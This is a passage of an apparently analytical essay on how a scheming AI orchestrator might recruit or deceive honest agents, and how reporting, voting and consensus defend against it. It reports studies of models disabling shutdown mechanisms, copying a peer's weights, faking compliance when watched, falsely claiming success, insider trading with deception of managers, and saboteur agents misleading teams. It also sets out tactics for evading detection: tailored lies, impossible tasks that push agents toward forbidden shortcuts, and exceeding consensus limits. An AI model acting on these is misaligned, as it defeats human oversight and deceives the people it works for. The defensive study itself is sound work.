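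A scheming orchestrator could also recreate the conditions that made OpenAI's agents so receptive. It could give a subagent a task that can't succeed as written, wait until the subagent is stuck and then suggest a forbidden shortcut. A company can make this harder by giving agents an easy way to report that a task is impossible without being penalized, so they have less need of the shortcut. In CaML's experiment, an option to report failure cut false claims of success to none in 30 conversations for Grok and one in 30 for Gemini, though it did nothing to stop the threats.

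## Whether honest agents would report a schemer that approached them

A scheming AI has to approach other agents to get their help, and any of them might tell a human. If the plan needs many helpers, one of them will probably report the schemer before it has enough. This is the strongest reply to the worry that a schemer could turn honest agents into tools, because it means that having many honest agents around is again a disadvantage for the schemer. But it requires at least one agent to report the schemer, and none of the agents in the Hugging Face attack reported anything.

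### The odds over fifty approaches

If a schemer makes 50 approaches and each has an independent 5% chance of leading to a report, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.95^50, or 7.7%. So even agents that nearly always kept quiet would expose it about 92% of the time.

Agents that run on the same model may not behave independently, though. Suppose they all share one disposition, and it is equally likely that they never report this kind of approach or that they report it 10% of the time. The average reporting rate is still 5%, but the schemer escapes notice 50.3% of the time (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9^50). Adding more of these agents can't bring that figure below 50%, because there is a 50% chance that none of them would ever report.

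The number of approaches matters even more. A schemer that needs only three approaches has about an 86% chance of going unreported under either assumption. So the exposure argument is strong against a plan that needs dozens of helpers but weak against one that needs a single access rule changed.

A schemer can also learn from the absence of reports. If the agents share a disposition and the first ten approaches lead to no report, the chance that these agents never report rises from 50% to 74%. The schemer can only infer this if it would find out about a report, which gives a company a reason to investigate quietly, but a quiet investigation delays the warning to everyone else.

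### Four steps from an approach to a response

For a report to stop the schemer, an agent has to notice that something is wrong, judge it worth raising and have a way to reach a human, and the human has to believe the report. If the first three steps each succeed half the time and the last succeeds 40% of the time, the chance that all four succeed is 5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4). If a company raised each step's success rate to 80%, that chance would be 41%, and approaching five agents would be about as risky for the schemer as approaching 50 was at 5%.

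The last two steps tend to fail for every agent at once, so all the agents can fail to expose a schemer even if each one judges its colleagues independently. If messages to humans go through an orchestrator and the orchestrator is the schemer, no report reaches a human. Reports also have no effect if the person who should read them has stopped reading them.

### Noticing a disloyal teammate

*Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) studied how agents respond to a disloyal teammate in a version of the video game Overcooked. Four GPT-5.4 mini agents made soup together and talked over a shared chat. In 540 of the 720 episodes, one agent had hidden instructions to misbehave about 30% of the time. Depending on the episode, it promised one thing and did another, took over its teammates' jobs, or left ingredients in inconvenient places.

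Teammates directed at least one correction at the disloyal player in 88–97% of episodes, but that count includes remarks such as a request to bring over a tomato, which don't show that the speaker suspected anything. Messages that both addressed the player and described the problem appeared in 61% of episodes with the promise-breaker, but only 31% with the player that misplaced ingredients. Teams recovered best from the broken promises and hardly at all from the misplaced ingredients. A misplaced ingredient causes trouble several steps later, at somebody else's station, and the harm from a relaxed access rule could be just as hard to trace.

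*How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* describes a smaller test, in which six agents running on an OpenAI coding model prepared a scientific report. One agent had a private briefing that presented five distortions of the study as scientific standards. When teammates detected the distortions, they always objected first. In one run, they then left out the saboteur's data and submitted an incomplete study. In another, the saboteur documented its change to the data as a proper method, and the auditor approved it.

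The auditor that caught the corrupted data reported it to the coordinating agent, which would have been useless if the coordinator had been the schemer. The saboteur had itself been deceived. The model had refused direct instructions to commit fraud, so the experimenter misled it about what good science required. Six sabotage runs with one model are too few to give reliable rates, but they suggest that colleagues may report a deceived agent instead of the schemer that deceived it.

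### Requests that leave nothing to report

An agent has something definite to report if a colleague openly asks it to join a plot or break a rule, but it may still give in. In Raghav (2026), *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, a peer pressed agents for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret. The agents revealed it in 66 of 152 episodes with one model and 146 of 238 with another.

A convincing deceptive request gives the agent much less to report. An agent that believes the earlier false story about a load test notices nothing wrong, so it never reaches the other three steps. If it has a slight doubt, it can only report that a colleague asked for an ordinary change. The schemer chooses which lie to tell, and the chance of a report may therefore be close to zero for a good lie and much higher for a clumsy one.

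A saboteur may not need to lie. *Who's the Mole?* (2025) studies malicious agents that hide their intentions from their teammates. In one example, such an agent persuades a programming team to add far too much error handling, which is "not technically incorrect" advice but makes the code less efficient and harder to read. A teammate could disagree with this advice without having grounds to accuse the agent of sabotage.

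Some lies can be discovered later, such as when a schemer justifies a change by citing an upcoming load test that never takes place, and the company can then use its records to trace who gave the false reason. A company can look for such lies without relying on agents to become suspicious, by checking the stated reasons for a random sample of requests against a source the agents can't edit. If it checks 10% of requests and each check would expose a lie, a schemer has a 66% chance of getting four false requests through undetected, but only a 12% chance of getting 20 through. Checks made after a request is carried out do little to prevent harm from irreversible actions.

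### Models that protect other models

An agent that notices something wrong might also keep quiet to protect another agent. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They found that leading models sometimes save another model from being shut down by breaking their instructions, a behavior the researchers call peer preservation.

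Each model worked at a fictional company, where it either graded another agent's work or managed files that included the other agent's parameters. If it did the job faithfully, the company would shut down the other agent. In one scenario, the model had to grade 20 answers designed to fail a benchmark. In another, it had to move files off a server that was about to close, but only those updated in 2025 or later. The other agent's parameters dated from 2024, so following the rule meant leaving them behind.

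All eight models protected the other agent at least some of the time, although nobody had told them to. They had only learned how well they had worked with it in the past, summarized as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. They inflated its grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism, copied its parameters to another server, or pretended to comply when they thought someone was watching. They did this most for trusted peers, but also for peers they recognized as uncooperative.

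*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports some of the highest rates. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's parameters to another server in up to 97%. Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism 31% of the time with a peer and 1% without one. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly and argued that its peer deserved an appeal, which interferes with the task but lets a human find out.

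It is unclear how well these rates apply to real companies. The scenarios put the model's task in direct conflict with another agent's survival, and the researchers list role-playing as a possible explanation. Shortly before, Google DeepMind had found that models' attempts to save themselves almost disappeared when prompts stopped stressing the importance of their goal. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team also tried the file scenarios in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, which companies use to run real agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still often copied the parameters.

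A replication by other researchers, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the models and confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but not its size. Its rates were within 10 percentage points of the original ones for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but differed by more than 20 points for Gemini 3 Flash. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash, possibly because Google had changed it. Longer reasoning made peer preservation more common in Gemini 3 Flash and less common in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, so a rate measured in one set-up may not hold in another.

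The replication also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. The four models tested this way protected the human about as much as the AI, which suggests they weren't acting out of loyalty to other AIs. *Coercion and Deception in AI-to-AI Management* (Woodward, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), described earlier, gives similar evidence. When Grok and Gemini models pressed an uncooperative colleague to do office work, they threatened it no less when it was a copy of themselves.

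An honest agent that expects its report to get a colleague deleted may soften the report or not send it. A company could make reporting easier by suspending the accused agent and keeping its parameters until a human has reviewed the case, which is close to what Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for. But the agents that models protected in these experiments had only performed badly, and models might give much less protection to a colleague that had just tried to recruit them into a plot.

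### What models report now

Researchers have mostly measured whether models report people, which is only indirect evidence about whether they would report other models. Anthropic's *Petri*, a tool that uses one AI to test another, placed models in fictional organizations and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the organizations' documents. Another model scored each conversation for whistleblowing from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.8 and GPT-5 about 0.25, though these scores aren't the share of cases in which a model made a report. The gap suggests that a company's choice of model could matter more than how many copies it runs.

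The scores also depended heavily on the instructions. In the original test, the models were free to act on their own. Without that freedom, every model's score fell to its lowest or near-lowest level, and GPT-5's dropped below 0.05. A coding agent with a narrow job description is closer to the test without that freedom.

Developers have reasons to discourage models from reporting too readily. Anthropic's constitution for Claude warns that Claude often doesn't know the wider situation, that someone may be deceiving it to provoke a harmful intervention, and that copies of it may repeat the same mistake. It therefore says that raising concerns or declining a task is preferable to drastic action. Telling an operator about a suspicious agent would count as raising a concern, so this guidance allows it. But a model that has learned to look for innocent explanations may also find one for a schemer's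 request.

An agent may also leave reporting to others. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) ran 22,500 trials with three models and compared the models' private reasoning with their answers. They found that simulated social pressure can weaken a model's independent reasoning, which they compare to the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help when others are present. They didn't test reporting, but if the presence of colleagues cut each agent's chance of reporting an approach from 5% to 1%, a schemer would have a 61% chance of going unreported after 50 approaches.

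A way to reach a human is less useful if agents expect to be penalized for using it. When Woodward and colleagues gave models no honest way to report failure, removing a warning that they would lose the account if they failed cut Gemini's false claims of success from about two thirds of conversations to 5 of 30. Grok lied about as often with or without the warning, so removing it helps with some models but not all.

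A more direct test would put a deceptive agent among honest ones that have ordinary tasks and a working channel to a human. Researchers could count the correct reports that reach the human, and also count the false reports in runs where every agent is honest.

### The cost of false alarms

A company could tell its agents to be more vigilant. Heo and colleagues tried this by telling the players to identify who was causing a problem and speak to that player directly. Teams with the player that misplaced ingredients improved from 2.7 soups per episode to 4.8. But teams with no disloyal player dropped from 8.0 to 5.0, because agents mistook ordinary mishaps for a teammate's failure and kept interrupting one another. This drop would probably be smaller if agents sent a note to a human instead of confronting each other during a three-minute game.

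The human would then have to sort through the notes. Suppose 50 agents each receive 100 messages a day from colleagues and wrongly report one in 1,000. They would file 150 false reports in 30 days. If a schemer approached agents 50 times in that period, and each approach had a 5% chance of being reported, the human would also receive two or three true reports.

Counting how many reports accuse each agent helps only a little at this rate. Each agent would be falsely reported about three times, and the schemer would be reported five or six times in total, but by chance about four honest agents would be reported six or more times. If agents wrongly reported only one message in 10,000, the schemer would be reported about three times, and probably no honest agent would be reported that often. Lowering the rate of false alarms can therefore expose a schemer even if honest agents get no better at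 noticing one.

Some reports may also be deliberately false. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) lists mislabeling among the failures observed in frontier models acting as autonomous agents, so a human can't assume that a model describes what it saw accurately. If the company suspended agents after a single accusation, a schemer could use a false report to remove a witness. Reports are safer to act on when they contain something a human can check. For example, a human can confirm in a minute that the load test isn't in the calendar, but can't easily check a report that an agent "seems evasive", because that could apply to almost any agent.

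## How correlated failures change the protection that numbers give

How well many honest agents protect a company depends on how many of them a scheming AI has to fool and whether they tend to be fooled together. Such correlated failures ruin some kinds of protection but help the company in one common situation.

### Votes and weakest links

Suppose a company has 11 honest agents that decide by majority vote, and a schemer has a 20% chance of hijacking each one. The schemer needs six agents to win. If the agents fail independently, it hijacks six or more only 1.2% of the time, and with 21 agents it would hijack a majority only 0.1% of the time. But if the agents are copies of each other and one trick works on all of them or none, the schemer wins the vote 20% of the time, the same as if the company had only one agent.

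For other tasks, the schemer needs to hijack only one agent. Suppose any of the 11 can open a server to outsiders. If the agents fail independently, the schemer has a 91% chance of finding one that will (1 − 0.8^11), and the chance rises with more agents, to over 99.99% with 50. If the agents all fail together, the chance stays at 20% however many there are, so the company is better off in that case.

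In the opposite case, any one agent can block a change, so the schemer has to fool all 11. If the agents failed independently, it would succeed about once in 49 million attempts.

| What the schemer needs | Agents fail independently | One trick works on all or none |
|---|---|---|
| One agent of 11 | 91% | 20% |
| A majority | 1.2% | 20% |
| All 11 | 0.000002% | 20% |

Real groups are somewhere in between. If the agents share one outcome 30% of the time and fail independently otherwise, a majority fails 6.8% of the time. Adding more agents can't bring that figure below 6% (0.3 × 20%).

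Agents can also fail together because some attacks are better than others. Suppose a third of the schemer's tricks fool each agent 60% of the time and the rest never work. The average is still 20%, but a good trick wins a majority of 11 agents 75% of the time, so the schemer wins 25% of votes overall. The company would do better relying on one agent, which the schemer would fool only 20% of the time. Voting makes the more likely outcome more certain, so it protects against tricks that usually fail but makes tricks that usually work succeed more often. A schemer that can tell which of its tricks are good will use only those.

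### The Byzantine generals

Since around 1980, computer scientists have studied how many bad members a group can tolerate. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagined generals who surround an enemy city and can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, but some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. The generals need a procedure that makes all the loyal lieutenants obey the same order. If the commander is loyal, it has to be the order he sent.

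No such procedure exists for three generals when one is a traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant gets an order to attack, but the second lieutenant tells him the commander ordered a retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent them different orders, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. He has to attack, in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor and really did tell the second lieutenant to retreat, the same reasoning makes the second lieutenant retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

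Larger groups have the same problem if a third or more of their members are traitors. If a procedure worked for such a group, three generals could use it to solve their own problem by each acting for a third of the members, but the three-general problem is impossible to solve. A group therefore needs at least 3m + 1 members to cope with m traitors.

In the company with 50 agents, the limit is 16 faulty members, since 3 × 16 + 1 = 49 and tolerating a 17th would require 52 agents. The schemer is one of the faulty members, so it passes the limit once it has hijacked 16 others. It could then tell some agents that a software release is frozen and others that it isn't, and the honest agents might have no reliable way to settle on one answer. If the schemer had an independent 20% chance of hijacking each of the other 49 agents, it would hijack at least 16 about 2.6% of the time. If it used a single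 trick that had a 20% chance of working on all of them and otherwise worked on none, it would pass the limit 20% of the time.

When enough members are loyal, they can succeed by comparing what they heard. With four generals, one of them a traitor, each lieutenant tells the others which order he received, then follows the majority of the three reports he has. The basic procedure takes up to (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − m − 1) messages for n generals, m of them traitors. That is 6 messages for four generals with one traitor, but about 2 × 10^27 for 50 generals with 16 traitors. Lamport and colleagues note that generals can combine messages to send fewer.

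Signatures remove the one-third limit. If nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter what he signed, the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are. If a commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants catch him as soon as they compare them. So a company that gives each agent its own key, and has agents pass on the signed originals, doesn't have to worry much about the number 16.

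### Where AI agents depart from the theorem

The result without signatures assumes that every message arrives unaltered and that the recipient knows who sent it and can tell when a message is missing. Ordinary software can mostly meet these conditions, though the message board in the Hugging Face attack didn't at first. The theorem also assumes that loyal members follow the procedure exactly, which is harder to guarantee with language models.

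In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on a number when none of them cared which. The groups often failed even with no malicious member, and larger groups did worse. A few malicious members reduced success further. The groups that failed usually ran out of time or stalled, and seldom settled on a subtly corrupted number. A schemer that wanted to delay a decision, such as whether to suspend it, might therefore need very little help.

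In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026), 15 honest agents running on a small Llama model sometimes failed to agree even when there were few enough malicious agents that agreement was provably possible. A filter that discards extreme proposals raised the success rate to about 100%. But the malicious agents in that test pushed toward extremes and didn't know about the filter. A schemer that knew about it could make moderate proposals instead.

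The number of faulty members can also change while the group is working. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the standard theory fixes this number in advance, but a compromise can spread from one AI agent to another. It concludes that the classical guarantees don't apply to networks of these agents.

Sometimes AI agents do much better than the limit. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), groups solving school mathematics problems stayed reliable with up to six of their seven members malicious (85.7%). The theorem covers a different case, in which only the commander knows the order. An honest agent can do the arithmetic itself and ignore the other agents, but it can't work out by itself whether the security team has approved a change.

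The theorem also guarantees only agreement, and the agents can agree on something false. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a faulty radar that feeds a missile defense system. Their procedure can make all the computers use the same reading, but it can't correct a wrong reading. A schemer that tells all 49 colleagues the same lie about a load test is like the faulty radar. Agents that believe the lie and relay it faithfully still count as loyal under the theorem, so the schemer can mislead the whole group without the number of disloyal agents exceeding the limit of 16.

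Lamport and colleagues suggest a majority vote as a defense against bad plans. A few traitors can swing the vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan is clearly bad. But each of those generals has observed the enemy himself, while agents that all read the same project notes are in effect relying on one general's observations.

### How often language models make the same mistake

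A company that builds its agents on different models may still find that they make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to about 12,000. On the first set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the second set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

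Models from the same company were more likely to make the same mistakes, but only by about two percentage points on the first set and seven on the second. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that trend continues, a company that buys from several developers will get models whose errors are less and less independent as models improve. Some of the agreement could be harmless, because two models that reject a wrong answer key for the same good reason would count as sharing an error.

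Kim and colleagues also had some of these models grade the others. The graders gave less accurate models too much credit, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake. An agent that reviews code could likewise approve flaws it would have written itself.

They then simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. Around 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if 20 firms had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants were presumably bad candidates, so shared errors don't explain the whole gap, but the 20 firms clearly didn't give each applicant 20 independent chances.

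An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions in a large test that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had guessed at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, depending on the question.

Results from this October are even less encouraging for voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A company that lets any agent object, and can check the objection, could in principle benefit from a lone correct agent that the other 14 would outvote. But checking every objection takes work, and many will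 be wrong.

These are all ordinary mistakes, and agents that share misconceptions about law might still differ in which lies they believe. The closest evidence on attacks is Zou's finding, mentioned earlier, that some attacks work on more than one model. The shared errors make it likely that hijackings are correlated too, but they don't show how strongly.

Copies of one model can resemble each other far more closely. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time and asked them to build a game together, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group was told to make something impressive, over half the agents built either a program that draws realistic light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents that chose similar projects ran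 into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

These agents started with nearly identical instructions. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different histories and may not all be Claude models, but still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation. The experiments also show how harmful similar behavior can be even without a schemer. In one run, agents that shared a system with limited capacity submitted 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

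Anderson argues that such correlation makes it more likely that many agents will suddenly turn, even if none of them had a hidden goal beforehand. If something in its situation causes one instance to misbehave, others in the same situation will probably misbehave too. He considers this less dangerous than a group of coordinated schemers, but thinks AI companies underestimate it. Correlation also undermines defense by numbers, which assumes that the honest majority will stay honest when the company needs it.

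### Teams that behave worse than a single agent

AI agents on a team don't necessarily restrain one another, even when none of them is deceiving the others. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of three in a simulated investment firm. The agents managed a portfolio and learned privately that two companies were about to merge, so trading on the news would be illegal. The researchers recorded whether the agents traded anyway, whether they hid the reason in their report, and whether they kept up the deception when their manager asked directly.

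In the teams, one agent gathered information, a second recommended a strategy, and a third made the trade and wrote the report. Nobody told any of them to use the private information, hide it or plot together. The tests covered seven open-weight models, four sets of instructions (from ethical to ruthless) and five kinds of pressure, with 100 runs for each combination.

Single agents made the forbidden trade in 35.4% of runs and teams in 68.2%. Single agents traded and then deceived the manager to the end in 31.0% of runs, and teams did so in 62.2%. Most of this difference comes from teams trading more often, since single agents and teams that made the trade wrote deceptive reports at about the same rate (90.8% and 91.4%). The team effect was strongest under what Onyame and colleagues call existential pressure, where 95.6% of teams made the trade.

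If three independent agents each favored the trade with a probability of 35.4% and decided by majority vote, they would make it 28.7% of the time. If any one of them could trigger the trade alone, they would make it 73% of the time. The teams' 68.2% is much closer to the second figure. That fits how they worked, since they didn't vote, and by the time the third agent had to decide, it might have received the tip as a colleague's professional recommendation. The comparison is rough because the three agents had different jobs.

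The experiment shows that adding colleagues can lower a group's standards, but it doesn't show hijacking. The agents that traded knew what the information was, and many concealed it deliberately, so they were closer to colluders than to unwitting tools. The experiment used one artificial scenario, and another AI model judged the results.

When agents share a model, a developer that fixes a weakness once can fix it in every copy. In the same study, training the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading, cut the teams' rate of forbidden trades from 68% to 37%. A second stage, in which a small honest model guided a larger one, reduced lasting deception from 62% to 15%.

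### One malicious member in a group discussion

Several experiments have put a lying agent into a group that answers questions together. The honest agents did worst in *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026), where three of them discussed hard multiple-choice questions with one malicious agent. The accuracy of the honest agents' majority vote fell from 69% to 25%. The malicious agent had no vote, so it must have caused the whole drop by changing the honest agents' minds.

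This attacker had special training for the task, and the honest agents ran on a fairly small model, so a schemer that does ordinary coding work might be much less persuasive. Ju and colleagues also found that training the honest agents on examples of the attack largely removed its effect.

Cruder attackers persuade fewer agents. In *MADBench* (2026), three attackers in a group of five gave the same wrong answer, and the group adopted it 28.3% of the time. But at most 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer gave it up. The attackers apparently succeeded mainly because their own answers counted toward the final decision. A schemer that hijacks several agents gains the same kind of influence without needing to persuade the rest.

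In *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker control of two of five agents. That is one more than the Byzantine limit for a group of five, and one short of a majority. On average across three models and three sets of questions, the group gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer 61% of the time when the attacker's two agents worked separately and 67% when they coordinated. The choice of model mattered far more than coordination. On general knowledge questions, coordinated attackers succeeded 24% of the time with Qwen-Plus and 69% with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is now very old.

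Luo and colleagues also tested a defense in which a model checks each message sentence by sentence, corrects errors and excludes suspicious agents from the vote. With GPT-5 Nano on the same questions, the defense raised the share of correct answers under a coordinated attack from 39% to 80%, but required processing about twice as much text. It works when the checker has the relevant facts, as it often does with quiz questions, but a checker without the company's calendar couldn't correct a claim about a load test.

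The misinformed agents in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) are closer to unwitting tools, because they had read false information but weren't malicious. When one agent was misinformed, letting the group debate was never significantly better than a plain vote, and on ethical questions it was worse with all three models tested. The misinformed agent persuaded some of the others during debate, but without debate, the others outvoted it. When two or three agents were misinformed, debate did better than a vote with two of the three models, by up to 24 percentage points.

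If a schemer has probably reached only one agent, a company should collect the agents' judgments before they talk to each other. If most of the agents may have read the same false record, a vote will confirm it, while a discussion at least gives an agent that knows better a chance to say so. The company usually won't know which situation it is in, so it could hold a vote and then a discussion, and treat any large change in the agents' judgments as a reason to involve a human.

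### Adding a member from another model family

An agent built on a different model might resist a liar that the other agents believe. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of three agents on hard mathematics problems. When three honest copies of Llama 3.1 70B discussed a problem, they rarely changed their answers in the first round, but 89% of the changes they made were to a wrong answer. When an honest gpt-oss-120b replaced one copy, only 35% of the changes were to a wrong answer. When the researchers told gpt-oss-120b to argue for a wrong answer, the share rose to 90%.

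The next experiment started with a group that already contained a malicious copy of Llama. On problems that both honest members had first solved correctly, at least one of them ended up wrong 31% of the time. Replacing one honest Llama with the honest newcomer cut this to 6%. With GPT-4.1 in place of Llama, the same change reduced the figure from 9% to 5%.

Mixing model families therefore seems to reduce the effect of a malicious member, but these tests probably overstate how much of that reduction comes from diversity. The added model may have been better at mathematics than Llama. It was also one of the two honest members whose answers counted, so part of the improvement could come from its own answers holding steady rather than from any help it gave the other honest member. A fairer test would replace a model with one from another family that was no more capable.

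A company also has to consider that the newcomer might be the schemer. Nilayam and colleagues calculate a break-even probability for this, below which adding a different model still reduces harmful changes on average. From their figures, it is about 98% for the Llama group and 88% for the GPT-4.1 group. The threshold for the Llama group is lower when the measure is final accuracy. By the last round, the honest members were right 42% of the time in the all-Llama group, 71% with an honest newcomer and 22% with a malicious one. On those numbers, the newcomer improves accuracy on average only if the chance that it is malicious is below about 59% (29 ÷ 49), which is still far higher than any company would accept for other reasons.
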